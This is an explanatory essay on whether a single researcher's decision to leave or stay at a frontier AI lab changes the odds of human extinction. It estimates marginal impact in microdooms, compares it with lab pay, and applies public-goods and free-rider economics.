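# Does one AI researcher's decision to quit or stay change the odds of human extinction?

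## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people who work at them think that AI could kill everyone. Some of these people do safety work, which is research, engineering or policy work to lower the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Others do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, for instance by training larger models. Some of these researchers reason that their own decision to quit or stay cannot change the odds that humanity survives, so they may decide on personal grounds such as money, family or peace of mind.

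The fear behind the decision is sincere, and the estimated risks are large. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan also cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that people in the field have been writing about the same worry since the mid-2000s, though outsiders often suspect a publicity stunt. Researchers also speak of existential risk, which is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

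Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%. Staying means spending more years on a technology that frightens them. Leaving may mean giving up a great deal of money. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger in September 2026, two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The researcher would like to know whether the decision would affect anything besides their own life.

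### Three arguments

It helps to set the reasoning out in premises, in the researcher's own voice. The survival argument gives a safety researcher a reason to carry on:

1. If AI kills everyone, it kills me.
2. I want to live.
3. My safety work lowers the chance that AI kills everyone.
4. So I have a personal reason to continue it, whatever I may owe to others.

The leaving argument is open to the same researcher on a worse day:

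1. If I left safety work, the chance of extinction would stay where it is.
2. Leaving could cost me something only by raising that chance.
3. So I lose nothing by leaving.

The staying argument belongs to someone who does capabilities work:

1. If I left capabilities work, the chance of extinction would stay where it is.
2. If I stay, I keep the pay and a position from which I can do some good.
3. When a choice does not affect the chance of extinction, other considerations should settle it.
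4. So I may as well stay.

The argument for leaving and the argument for staying both assume that one person's effect on the odds is negligible, yet they reach opposite conclusions. The premise alone supports neither, because once the odds drop out, the decision depends on what the person wants. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, applies the premise to the enthusiasts who build AI and draws a third conclusion, that they would do better to go home, see their families and grow an orchard than to work hundred-hour weeks on something that will happen "without you anyway". An enthusiast who cared more about pay than about orchards could accept the same premise and stay.

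The shared premise defeats the survival argument because it contradicts the claim that the researcher's safety work lowers the risk. People miss this because the danger is so large, but a large danger alone is not a reason to do anything in particular. P(stay) is the chance of extinction if the researcher stays, and P(leave) is the chance if the researcher leaves. The survival argument depends on the difference, P(leave) − P(stay), and on how much the researcher wants to live. If both chances are 10%, the researcher is in terrible danger but has no survival reason to keep working. If leaving would raise the chance from 10% to 10.001%, the researcher has a survival reason to stay, and its strength depends on that increase of 0.001 percentage points.

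So a safety researcher cannot consistently accept both the survival argument and the leaving argument. But someone could accept the survival argument about safety work and the staying argument about capabilities work if they had some reason to think safety researchers are harder to replace than capabilities researchers.

The argument for staying also has a difficulty, because it assumes that the harm a researcher does makes no difference but the good does. This can be consistent if, for example, a successor would train the models equally well but be slower to raise the alarm in meetings. The researcher still has to show that this is true, which saying "do what good I can" doesn't do.

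Two further assumptions usually go unstated. The first is that researchers affect the odds of extinction only through their own work, so colleagues, journalists and governments don't react when someone quits. The second is that only the odds matter, so it isn't wrong to help build something dangerous that others would have built anyway. If either assumption is false, the arguments for leaving and for staying both fail, or at least need repair.

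Another complication is that the same arguments are available to everyone. Researchers who reason alike make correlated choices, so each person's choice is evidence of what the others will choose, even though it doesn't cause their choices. Alberto half-jokingly imagines a cycle in which worried staff leave because they cannot help and enthusiasts leave because they are not needed, until so many have gone that progress stops. Then the danger recedes, some of them come back, and the cycle begins again.

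### What one person adds

Someone deciding whether to leave a group should consider their marginal contribution, which is what one more person adds or one fewer removes, rather than the group's achievement divided by the number of people in it. Suppose ten safety researchers test a new model before its release and find 100 flaws, ten each. The average contribution is ten flaws. If one of them had stayed at home, the other nine would have found seven of that person's ten during their own testing, for a total of 97. The marginal contribution is therefore three flaws.

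Now suppose the lab hires a successor, who finds two of the three missing flaws. The counterfactual effect of the departure is the difference between what happens if the person leaves and what would have happened otherwise. Here it shrinks to one missed flaw. Because the person left, others do nine-tenths of the work that person would have done, so the replacement rate is 90%.

One researcher's small contribution can decide whether a lab releases a model, or it can have no effect. If the lab delays any release in which testers find at least 100 flaws, and they find only 99 because the researcher who would have found one more has quit, then the departure is pivotal, because the lab releases a model it would otherwise have delayed. If the threshold is 50, the lab delays the release either way. The researcher seldom knows the threshold in advance.

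The usual unit for extinction risk is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an existential catastrophe. Someone whose work lowers the risk from 10% to 9.999% has removed ten microdooms.

A lower risk of extinction is also a public good, a benefit that everyone gets whether or not they helped to produce it. A safety researcher who quits still benefits from whatever safety the remaining colleagues achieve. Economists would call that person a free rider, because they benefit from work they leave to others. *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* points out a difference between extinction and the standard commons problems. In most of those, a person who behaves well among people who behave badly ends up worse off, even if the effort to protect the common resource succeeds. A person who did far more than their share to prevent extinction would still come out well ahead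 if the effort succeeded. That is encouraging only to someone who thinks their own share could decide whether the effort succeeds, so the argument still depends on the researcher's marginal contribution.

### Four meanings of "negligible"

People who call one researcher's effect negligible may be making quite different claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

Taken literally, the argument says that one researcher's decision has zero effect. In 2024 the pseudonymous commentator Roon wrote that almost nothing had to change for the field to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do what people can do), and that worrying about the timing was "idle anxiety, outside your control". Zvi records the obvious reply in *Read the Roon*: talented people have to build AGI, at very large cost, and society could plausibly prevent or redirect them. This reply doesn't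 settle the question about one person, because people may be able to stop AGI together even if no individual can. But it does show that the effect can't be zero for everyone. If all the builders quit, progress would at least slow, so if they quit one at a time, at least one departure would have to make a difference, though not necessarily the first.

A more modest claim is that one researcher's decision has an effect too small to matter to that researcher. *AI risk and the rational voter* argues this by analogy with elections. One vote almost never decides a race, so voters have little reason to study policy, and the economist Bryan Caplan concluded that they may as well believe whatever suits them. The essay argues that a lab worker is closer to a backbencher than to a voter, with more influence but still not much. Even if the average lab worker raises extinction risk by 0.001%, according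 to the essay, it may be "plausibly rational to round that to zero" given the incentives on the other side. The essay makes an exception for lab leaders, senior politicians and some specific employees.

In the essay, "rational" means serving a person's interests as that person honestly sees them, and those interests can include other people. Read as percentage points, 0.001% is ten microdooms. For the worker alone, that is a one in 100,000 chance of dying, but across eight billion people it is 80,000 expected deaths. A selfish worker might well ignore the personal risk, but a worker who cares about strangers would need a strong reason to ignore the expected deaths.

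People may disregard an effect even when it isn't tiny. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, describes a person who can deploy the largest model to date or try to call the project off. The person sees a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one, and values the future of humanity highly, though not ten times as highly as their own career. One per cent of that future is then worth less than a tenth of a career to them, and calling off the project would be a serious loss, so they deploy the model. A 1% risk is 10,000 microdooms, so calling it "too small to matter" reflects the person's priorities much more than the size of the risk.

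A researcher might do very important work and still change nothing by leaving, if someone equally good replaces them. AI Impacts describes the collective result of this reasoning. When everyone expects others to use dangerous systems anyway, even people who would have refused if the decision were theirs alone have a reason to use them. Companies are in the same position. Leaders of the field increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but no single lab can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

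The step from companies to individuals is weaker than it looks. A rival might build the same model if Anthropic closed tomorrow, but that doesn't show that Anthropic could replace one researcher with someone as good, or how long that would take. The labs' own case for racing is also hard to reconcile with the idea that one builder is as good as another. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reported. Some researchers believe a stronger version, according to Goedecke. They think superintelligent AI is coming regardless, so a person who could build it well may have a duty to build it first, which follows only if it matters a great deal who builds it.

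The remaining possibility is that the effect is too uncertain to estimate, and may be either good or bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, wrote that this "sign-uncertainty" affects most action on AI. But not knowing an effect is different from knowing that it is zero. Suppose a researcher's work will either remove ten microdooms or add ten. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected effect is zero. If the good outcome has a 60% chance, the expected effect is two microdooms removed. Someone who cannot say whether the outcomes are equally likely has no estimate, and so cannot conclude that nothing is lost by leaving. Only two of the four claims would support that conclusion, namely that the effect is truly zero or that the researcher would be completely replaced.

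### The researchers who stay

People inside the labs do reason along these lines. Coxon had spent about three years on capabilities work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and talked to many colleagues before resigning. Their disagreements were mostly not about the danger. In an interview with Booth (2026), *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among those who stayed. They had accepted that the race was happening, and felt that "the best thing they can do is put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. Apart from the pay, that is the argument for staying. In a resignation post quoted by Nolan, Coxon asked them whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

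This is second-hand evidence, from someone who had rejected the reasoning, about people who had accepted it. It also doesn't show which claim they had accepted. "It's happening anyway" could mean that nobody can change the outcome, or only that the lab would replace anyone who quit. Some staff may not need an argument. Coxon told Booth that many more people at OpenAI than at Anthropic were there just for the money or had not really thought about the stakes. Qureshi reports that the writer Jasmine Sun found a smaller group of AI researchers who are indifferent to a future run by AIs, or even prefer one.

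Carlsmith's case suggests that not everyone who stays relies on the staying argument. Carlsmith gives a double-digit probability to AI destroying humanity's future and thinks no company should be in a position to impose such a risk, but joined Anthropic anyway to help design the character of its model Claude. The post announcing the move treats the company's overall effect and the effect of one person's working there as separate questions, and says that the first need not settle the second. This is marginal reasoning, but it leads to the hope of having a useful effect and doesn't require one person's contribution to be negligible. The post applies the idea that someone else would build superintelligence anyway to companies, as the only viable justification for any of them to try to build it.

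Other staff have looked for a way to act together. Axios reported that by the end of July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Marks wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). It makes sense to sign and stay if one departure would do little and a binding agreement would do a lot. But signing is a much smaller sacrifice than quitting, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of what the signatories think their own resignations would achieve.

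## How much does one safety researcher change the odds?

The argument for leaving assumes that a safety researcher's departure would not change the chance of extinction. People in the field have estimated how much one researcher's whole career changes it, and most of their answers lie between one in a million (one microdoom) and a few hundred in a million. The estimates are crude, but the arithmetic is short, so it is easy to see which assumptions they depend on.

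### Three simple models

Three of the estimates date from 2023, when roughly 350 people worked on AI safety. All three are based on an existential risk from AI above 20%, but they differ in how credit for lowering that risk is divided.

In the logarithmic model, returns diminish as the field grows. Let N be the ideal size of the safety workforce, and R the amount by which a workforce of that size would lower the risk. A workforce of n people then lowers the risk by

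R × ln(n) / ln(N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. One more person lowers it by the slope of this curve, which is about R / (n × ln N). With R at 20 percentage points, N at 100,000 and n at 350, that is 0.2 / (350 × 11.5), which gives the published figure of 49 microdooms per career.

With n = 350, the first formula gives a reduction of about 10 percentage points, so a few hundred people had already achieved half of what 100,000 could. Every doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by the same 1.2 points, whether the field grows from 50,000 people to 100,000 or from one person to two. It is hard to believe that the second person ever to work on AI safety lowered the risk of extinction by more than a percentage point.

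This doesn't refute the figure of 49 microdooms, which depends only on the slope of the curve at 350 people. Someone could think the early field achieved almost nothing and still expect the next doubling to remove 1.2 points of risk. Whether that expectation is plausible matters more than the size of the ideal workforce, N, which has little effect on the result. Raising N from 100,000 to 10 million lowers it from 49 microdooms to 35. The amount of risk the ideal workforce could remove, R, has a much larger effect. If R were two points instead of 20, one career would be worth about five microdooms.

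The logarithmic model treats all researchers as equally productive, while the Pareto model assumes that 10% of them account for 90% of the impact. If 350 people together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, about 35 of them account for nine of those points under the Pareto model. The mean is 286 microdooms per researcher, but the median researcher removes only 31, and even one at the 90th percentile removes only 269.

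The simplest model is linear and assumes that each newcomer lowers the risk by the same amount. If growth from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, each newcomer would lower it by about 10 microdooms.

### How many people share the work

The field has grown since then. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI rose from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. The models' figure of 350 was a fair guess for its time, since *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) put the number at about 400.

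Known safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. With n = 1,100, the logarithmic model's estimate falls from 49 microdooms to about 16. The table shows the results for all the models when only n changes.

| Model | Microdooms per career, 350 people | Microdooms per career, 1,100 people |
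|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 49 | 16 |
| Pareto, mean | 286 | 91 |
| Pareto, median | 31 | 10 |
| Linear | 10 | 10 |

The linear figure stays the same because the model assumes no diminishing returns. This assumption is the model's weakness, because it implies the field could triple without using up any of its best opportunities.

Even 1,100 is probably too low. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has nearly 1,000 former students in full-time safety jobs, according to 80,000 Hours. One training organisation is unlikely to have taught almost the whole field. Many researchers also work on safety at universities and companies that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. Of 954 safety papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, only about 150 had backing from a recognised safety organisation or funder. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours,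 is confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people work on misalignment alone, the danger that an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend. With 3,000 people, the logarithmic model gives six microdooms per career, and with 9,000 it gives two.

Narrower definitions give smaller counts. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people responsible for safety at the leading AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight. *PSA*, a post from June 2026, uses an even narrower definition and argues that almost nobody works directly on how to align a superintelligent AI. Its two authors work on AI safety but not on alignment, and they accept that much of their colleagues' work is meant to help indirectly. A more generous reading of "directly" gives a few hundred people.

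A narrower definition that shrinks n has to shrink R too, or each person will look more important than they are. If only 300 people count as doing the real work, R can't also include what the evaluators, security engineers and policy staff would achieve.

### Average and marginal impact

The Pareto figures in the table are averages, but someone thinking of quitting needs the marginal contribution. In the logarithmic model, the average contribution in a field of n people is ln(n) times the marginal one, or about six times as large at 350 people and seven times at 1,100. That model's average for 2023 is 291 microdooms, close to the Pareto mean of 286. The two models therefore roughly agree on how much the field had achieved, and most of the gap between 49 and 286 comes from comparing a marginal contribution with an average.

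If researchers are as unequal in impact as in the Pareto model, the marginal figure of 16 microdooms for a field of 1,100 people implies that the median researcher removes roughly two microdooms and a researcher at the 90th percentile roughly 15. The median figure is lower than most of the published ones, but it is closer to the risk that a typical researcher's departure would add.

Another estimate of the value of a safety career had the same problem. It gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster in cases where AI would otherwise turn out misaligned, then divided that chance by the number of people expected to join the field. If that number were 1,000, each person would account for 100 microdooms. The objection was that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. If 500 people had an 8% chance, the next 500 would add only two percentage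 points between them, or 40 microdooms each. The estimate's creator accepted this and added a correction based on how much worse things would be if the community were half the size.

The same critic suggested starting from doublings of effort, and thought the next one might plausibly remove 5% to 10% of the remaining risk. If the starting risk is 20% and effort is measured by headcount, the next person in a field of 1,100 would remove between 13 and 28 microdooms. The logarithmic model's 16 falls within this range. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both figures rest on someone's judgment of what a doubling would do.

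Across a field of a thousand people with many separate projects, diminishing returns seem the better default, since people tend to take up the most promising work first. But returns may not diminish. One brilliant researcher may have no hope of making AI safe alone, while a whole organisation built around that person's ideas might manage it. The people who complete that team would then add more than the average member, and losing one of them could undo much of what the others have done. Nobody knows how returns change with the number of researchers well enough to rule this out.

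### Why the starting risk matters

The three models treat the amount of risk that safety work can remove as constant, but it should depend on how much danger there is to begin with. Safety work makes the most difference when the risk is somewhere in the middle. If catastrophe is almost certain, a modest improvement in safety techniques will probably not be enough to prevent it, and if catastrophe is very unlikely, there is little risk to remove.

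One way to express this is to suppose that a given piece of work changes the odds of catastrophe by a fixed proportion. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the odds are p/(1−p), so a risk of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and a risk of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Cutting the odds by a fixed proportion is the same as lowering their logarithm, the log-odds, by a fixed amount. The slope of the log-odds with respect to p is 1/(p(1−p)). For a small shift, therefore:

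change in p ≈ shift in log-odds × p(1−p)

The last factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the same work removes about 25 times as much risk at 50% as at 99%.

Well-known people in AI disagree enough about the risk of extinction to affect the estimate of what one researcher can change. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects their estimates: 99.99% from the safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. If a researcher's work lowers the log-odds by 0.0001, it lowers the risk by 16 microdooms on Musk's estimate, between 9 and 19 on Amodei's, and a hundredth of a microdoom on Yampolskiy's. Hinton calls all such numbers wild guesses, but the result varies less than threefold for starting risks between 10% and 50%, and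 only extreme estimates change it by orders of magnitude.

A researcher who is nearly certain of doom thus has a much better case for the leaving argument than one who puts the risk at 10%. This strange result depends on the log-odds assumption, which is a convenient simplification. The general formula would not apply to someone who believed that catastrophe was 99% likely but that one neglected research programme would prevent it if it had 20 more people.

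Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI catastrophe is nearly certain. In 2022 he proposed that people stop aiming for survival, which he considered out of reach, and instead help humanity "die with dignity", measured in log-odds of survival. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% removes 10,000 microdooms, while raising it from 0.01% to 0.02% removes only 100, but the two gains are almost equal in log-odds. The log-odds scale therefore makes it easier to tell good work from bad when the chances of survival are all close to zero. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the log-odds goal for the sake of argument but objects to the slogan as depressing and demotivating. The alternative slogan comes from card games, where a player's outs are the cards that could still win a losing hand.

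Log-odds can measure how good a researcher's work is, but they are a poor guide to what the researcher would personally gain from it. Someone who wants to live cares about the probability of living, so reducing extinction risk by 100 microdooms (0.01 percentage points) is worth a hundredth as much to them as reducing it by 10,000 (1 percentage point), whatever the change in log-odds.

People may still be able to influence a risk that is high. *Have we already lost?* (2026), written by a safety researcher who had grown more pessimistic since 2024, considers whether doom is now both likely and "effectively outside of our control", and concludes that it is not. On the log-odds view, p(1−p) gets very small near certainty but reaches zero only at certainty, so even a pessimist needs a further reason to say that a researcher's work has no effect.

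### How far to trust the estimates

Every figure so far depends on an assumed amount of avoidable risk, which is 20 points in the logarithmic model and 10 points in the other two. Nobody has measured these amounts, and the results are proportional to them. A sceptic who thinks the entire field can remove only a tenth of a point would divide the answer by 100 or more.

These estimates also can't be checked against outcomes. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can compare villages that received them with villages that didn't, but humanity will get only one outcome. If it survives, no one will be able to tell whether the risk had been 10% or 9.9984%, a difference of 16 microdooms. Researchers can observe whether a safety technique works on current models and whether a lab adopts it, but how much that changes the chance of extinction remains a judgement. Separately, some people distrust any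 expected value that rests on such tiny probabilities.

Microdooms can mislead because they measure the total chance of an existential catastrophe over all time. Two people could agree on how much safer a project makes the next decade and still disagree enormously about its value in microdooms. The whole gain counts if the danger ends with that decade. But if each later decade is just as dangerous, humanity will probably succumb in one of them anyway, and most of the gain disappears.

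For someone deciding whether to quit, three other corrections matter more.

The models estimate the value of a whole career, but a researcher who leaves today gives up only the remaining years. If half of the career's useful work is already done, leaving forfeits half of the estimated value. If advanced AI arrives soon, few useful years may be left for anyone, although those years might be the most important.

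Others might also have reached the same results a little later. If colleagues, or an AI system doing research, would have made a discovery a year later, making it now helps only if the extra year matters. If a dangerous system is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, the chance that it arrives during the head start is one in ten, and 16 microdooms become 1.6. This estimate probably undervalues work that others can build on, since finding a basic technique a year early can bring forward everything that follows from it. It may overvalue work on today's models that will be useless on their successors.

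Finally, researchers differ greatly in how much they affect the odds. A student choosing a career can reasonably use the mean effect, because they might become one of the few researchers who matter most. A researcher with five years' experience has evidence about their own effect, which will point most people towards the median and some well above it. 80,000 Hours reports that the field has many people early in their careers but few seasoned managers, and that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the next best. When a senior researcher who supervises ten juniors leaves, the field loses that supervision as well as the researcher's own papers.

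These corrections mostly lower the estimate, and for a typical researcher they could bring it below one microdoom. One microdoom is still 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. We can't tell from the models whether the true figure is 16 microdooms rather than 1 or 50, but it would be exactly zero only if the whole field achieved nothing or would achieve just as much with one person fewer, and nobody has defended either assumption.

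### Whether safety work can raise the risk

But the true figure could be negative. Some people think the safety field has done more harm than good so far. According to 80,000 Hours, their reasons include that the field may have sped up AI by drawing attention to its economic potential, and may have made political cooperation harder by associating safety with liberal politics.

Critics give other examples of how concern for safety may increase the danger. Fear of dangerous AI helped motivate people to found several frontier labs, which then raced one another. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, which made chatbots far more useful to paying customers. A respected safety team may make a lab more attractive to idealistic engineers and help the lab resist regulation. If safety staff fix small failures, the public may never see the warnings that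 would have led people to demand a halt.

The logarithmic model gives a rough estimate of how much a researcher would have to speed up AI to cancel out their contribution to safety. The technical side of the safety field has grown by about 21% a year. In the model, a year of that growth removes about 3,300 microdooms, or nine a day. If dangerous AI arrived sooner, the safety field would have less time to grow, and each lost day would leave those nine microdooms in place. So a researcher who removes 16 microdooms over a career, but whose work also brings dangerous AI forward by two days, has done slightly more harm than good. Two days would be a large effect for one person to have on a worldwide industry, but not for a popular technique, and the people who develop popular techniques are the same ones who raise the average in the Pareto model.

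Defenders can answer that acceleration, too, should be discounted when others would soon have found the same result. If the labs would have invented training on human feedback within months because they needed it to sell their products, then the safety researchers who invented it first did little to speed up AI progress. This is a good reply, but it also reduces the safety benefit those researchers can claim for the technique, because the labs would soon have produced that benefit without them.

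Another answer is that slower progress isn't always safer. If companies pause while computing power continues to accumulate, progress could later jump more suddenly and dangerously. The size of this risk depends on what drives the build-up. Much of the demand for AI chips comes from the labs themselves, so a slowdown at the labs would also slow the build-up.

The more convincing defence is to judge each kind of work separately. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does little to make the model more capable, and a lab has its own commercial reasons to want the answer. Making a model follow customers' instructions more reliably may be a step towards keeping powerful systems under control, but it certainly improves the product. For people who believe that most current safety work is harmful, 80,000 Hours similarly suggest supporting the specific work they consider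 beneficial.

This means a researcher at a lab can learn more from an honest look at their own project than from the average over the whole field. If the project mainly makes a product sell better, leaving might lower the risk. The argument for leaving would then reach a correct conclusion from a false premise.

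## Does a researcher's own survival give enough reason to keep working?

If a safety researcher has examined their own project closely and is confident that it lowers the risk of extinction, their own survival gives them a reason to keep working. Economists have a way to quantify how much weight that reason should carry.

### The selfish sum

Economists work out the value of a statistical life from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 100,000 people each face a one-in-100,000 chance of dying on a dangerous road, so about one of them will die. If each would pay $142 to remove the danger, together they would pay $14.2 million to save one life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this as the current official figure, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The figure only makes sense for small changes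 in risk, such as one researcher's effect on the odds of extinction. It isn't a price at which anyone would agree to die.

The logarithmic model's estimate for 2023 was that one safety career lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by 49 microdooms, or 49 in a million. If such a catastrophe would kill the researcher, the career lowers their own chance of dying by the same amount. At a rounded value of $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $490 to them, or only about $12 for each year of a 40-year career. At the department's figure, it is worth $696. With today's larger field, the estimate is 16 microdooms per career, which is worth $160 at the rounded value.

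The same 49 microdooms amount to about 390,000 expected lives saved among eight billion people, so almost all of the career's benefit goes to people other than the researcher.

About 40,000 Americans die in traffic each year, so the average American has a 49-in-a-million chance of dying this way over roughly five months. A researcher who cared only about staying alive would gain as much from avoiding traffic for five months as from a lifetime of safety research.

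Some researchers may value their own lives at far more than $10 million, particularly if they are rich or expect AI to cure ageing, but the $490 rises only in proportion. If someone hoped to live for 1,000 years and valued that at 25 times the usual figure, a whole career would give them safety worth about $12,000.

Even slight concern for other people gives a researcher much more reason to keep working than their own survival does. Suppose a researcher would give up only $10 to save a stranger's life, a millionth of the value they put on their own. For them, 390,000 strangers' lives are worth $3.9 million, about 8,000 times the selfish benefit. So a researcher who says "I do this because I don't want to die" is probably either mistaken about the size of their effect or leaving out most of their motive.

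A purely selfish person also has no special reason to fear extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model people who face a yearly chance m of dying individually and a yearly chance M that humanity dies out. Someone who cares only about their own consumption values what they will consume in t years in proportion to

(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

The two risks enter the formula in the same way, so it makes no difference to this person whether a heart attack or an AI kills them. It does make a difference to people who care about their descendants, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

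Growiec and Prettner also find that people who take extinction seriously become more impatient, and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it. If M is 1%, a benefit 30 years away loses about a quarter of its value. This may discourage someone from starting a research programme that will take decades to produce results. It matters much less for someone who expects the danger within ten years, since a benefit ten years away loses only about a tenth of its value.

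### Pay at the labs and outside them

*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compensation cost averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 million a year. At that rate, an employee earns $490 in less than an hour. Fortune (2026) reported that stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per OpenAI employee in 2025. A researcher would have to value their own life at about $26 billion for 49 microdooms to be worth one year of Anthropic's average pay.

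Employees may also have a lot of equity. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its employees held shares worth about $44 million each on average, and at least 400 early hires stood to be worth $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows how the average is calculated: the value of all the shares tied to options and stock units, at $83 each, is divided by about 5,300 staff. This doesn't subtract what option holders have to pay to turn their options into shares. The early hires also pull the average up, so a recent recruit probably has much less.

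Independent safety work pays well by ordinary standards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists a pay range of $286,000 to $503,000 a year in its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. An earlier METR advertisement for someone to lead a line of research gave a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000. METR may well be at the upper end for nonprofits. Even so, the middle of its newer range is about $900,000 a year below Anthropic's average.

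The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's average covers all its staff and includes stock, but the gap is so wide that this hardly affects the conclusion. To choose METR over a lab purely for their own survival, a researcher would have to think the move lowered their chance of dying by about nine percentage points for every year they worked there, and nobody thinks one evaluator has that large an effect.

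The equity is a weaker reason to stay than its size suggests, because people who leave normally keep their vested shares. The financial reason to stay is the stock they would forfeit, as Coxon did, and the pay they would no longer earn. Going public may weaken that reason further, because employees could sell shares, and someone who already has several million dollars in the bank has less use for another million. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, with another 35% eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

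Researchers can also donate their lab pay. At $400,000 a year, $44 million would pay for 110 years of an independent researcher's work. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and a less wealthy colleague who did the same might fund far more safety research than they could do themselves. This would be a good reason to stay, but it has almost nothing to do with the donor's own survival.

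### Free riders and selective incentives

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group may fail to act in its members' common interest. Each member compares what they would give up by contributing with their own share of the benefit. In a small group, one person's share may be large enough to outweigh the sacrifice, and that person will provide the benefit even if nobody helps. In a large group, each share is tiny, so a self-interested member leaves the work to others, even though all would be better off if everyone contributed.

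Everyone alive benefits from preventing human extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply. Even a large country gets only part of the benefit, and most of the people who would benefit haven't been born yet and can't pay for it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that winning the race to build advanced AI gives no protection, since the winner could die along with the losers.

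Olson argued that large groups sometimes organise because of "selective incentives", rewards that go only to those who take part, and that their lobbying is a by-product. American doctors had a common interest in political lobbying, but many joined their national association for its journal and for help with malpractice suits. Farmers joined their organisations partly for cheap insurance.

Safety researchers have selective incentives too. They get a salary and the respect of people they admire, and they work on problems many of them would find absorbing even if nothing depended on the answers. A free rider outside the field gets the same protection from extinction but none of these other benefits. Those benefits may be enough to explain why a self-interested person would do safety work for decades despite the $490.

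Whether the incentives produce safety depends on what they reward. METR pays people to test models for danger, so a selfish employee who wants the salary has to do some testing. A frontier lab rewards people for staying. Its safety and capabilities researchers hold the same kind of shares, which gain value when the products sell. A safety researcher there could move to a team that trains larger models, keep the pay and much of the status, and might find the work more interesting. Private rewards therefore keep researchers at the lab but only weakly favour one kind of work over the other.

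Money doesn't keep every researcher in a job, either. Kabir mentions one who left Meta in September 2026 after one year, despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. According to Fore, Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than about the money. Such people are harder to keep with pay alone and more likely to be persuaded by an argument about the effects of their work.

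### What a selfish population would pay for

The protection from one research career is worth $490 to the researcher personally, too little for a completely selfish person to do the work without pay. But each of roughly 340 million Americans would get the same protection, for a total benefit of about $167 billion. A 40-year career at $400,000 a year costs $16 million. Even if the estimate of 49 microdooms were a thousand times too high, the benefit to Americans alone would be about ten times the cost, so a population of completely selfish people would vote to fund the researcher.

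In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) models the collective decision, starting from the value of a life. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American income of about $85,000 a year. Covid-19 is a rough precedent, since the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

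In the baseline version of the model, people care only about themselves, and AI brings a 1% risk of extinction, which would occur after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level averages 8.1%. The best choice is to spend nothing in 33.1% of the simulations, because the risk is very low or money does too little to reduce it.

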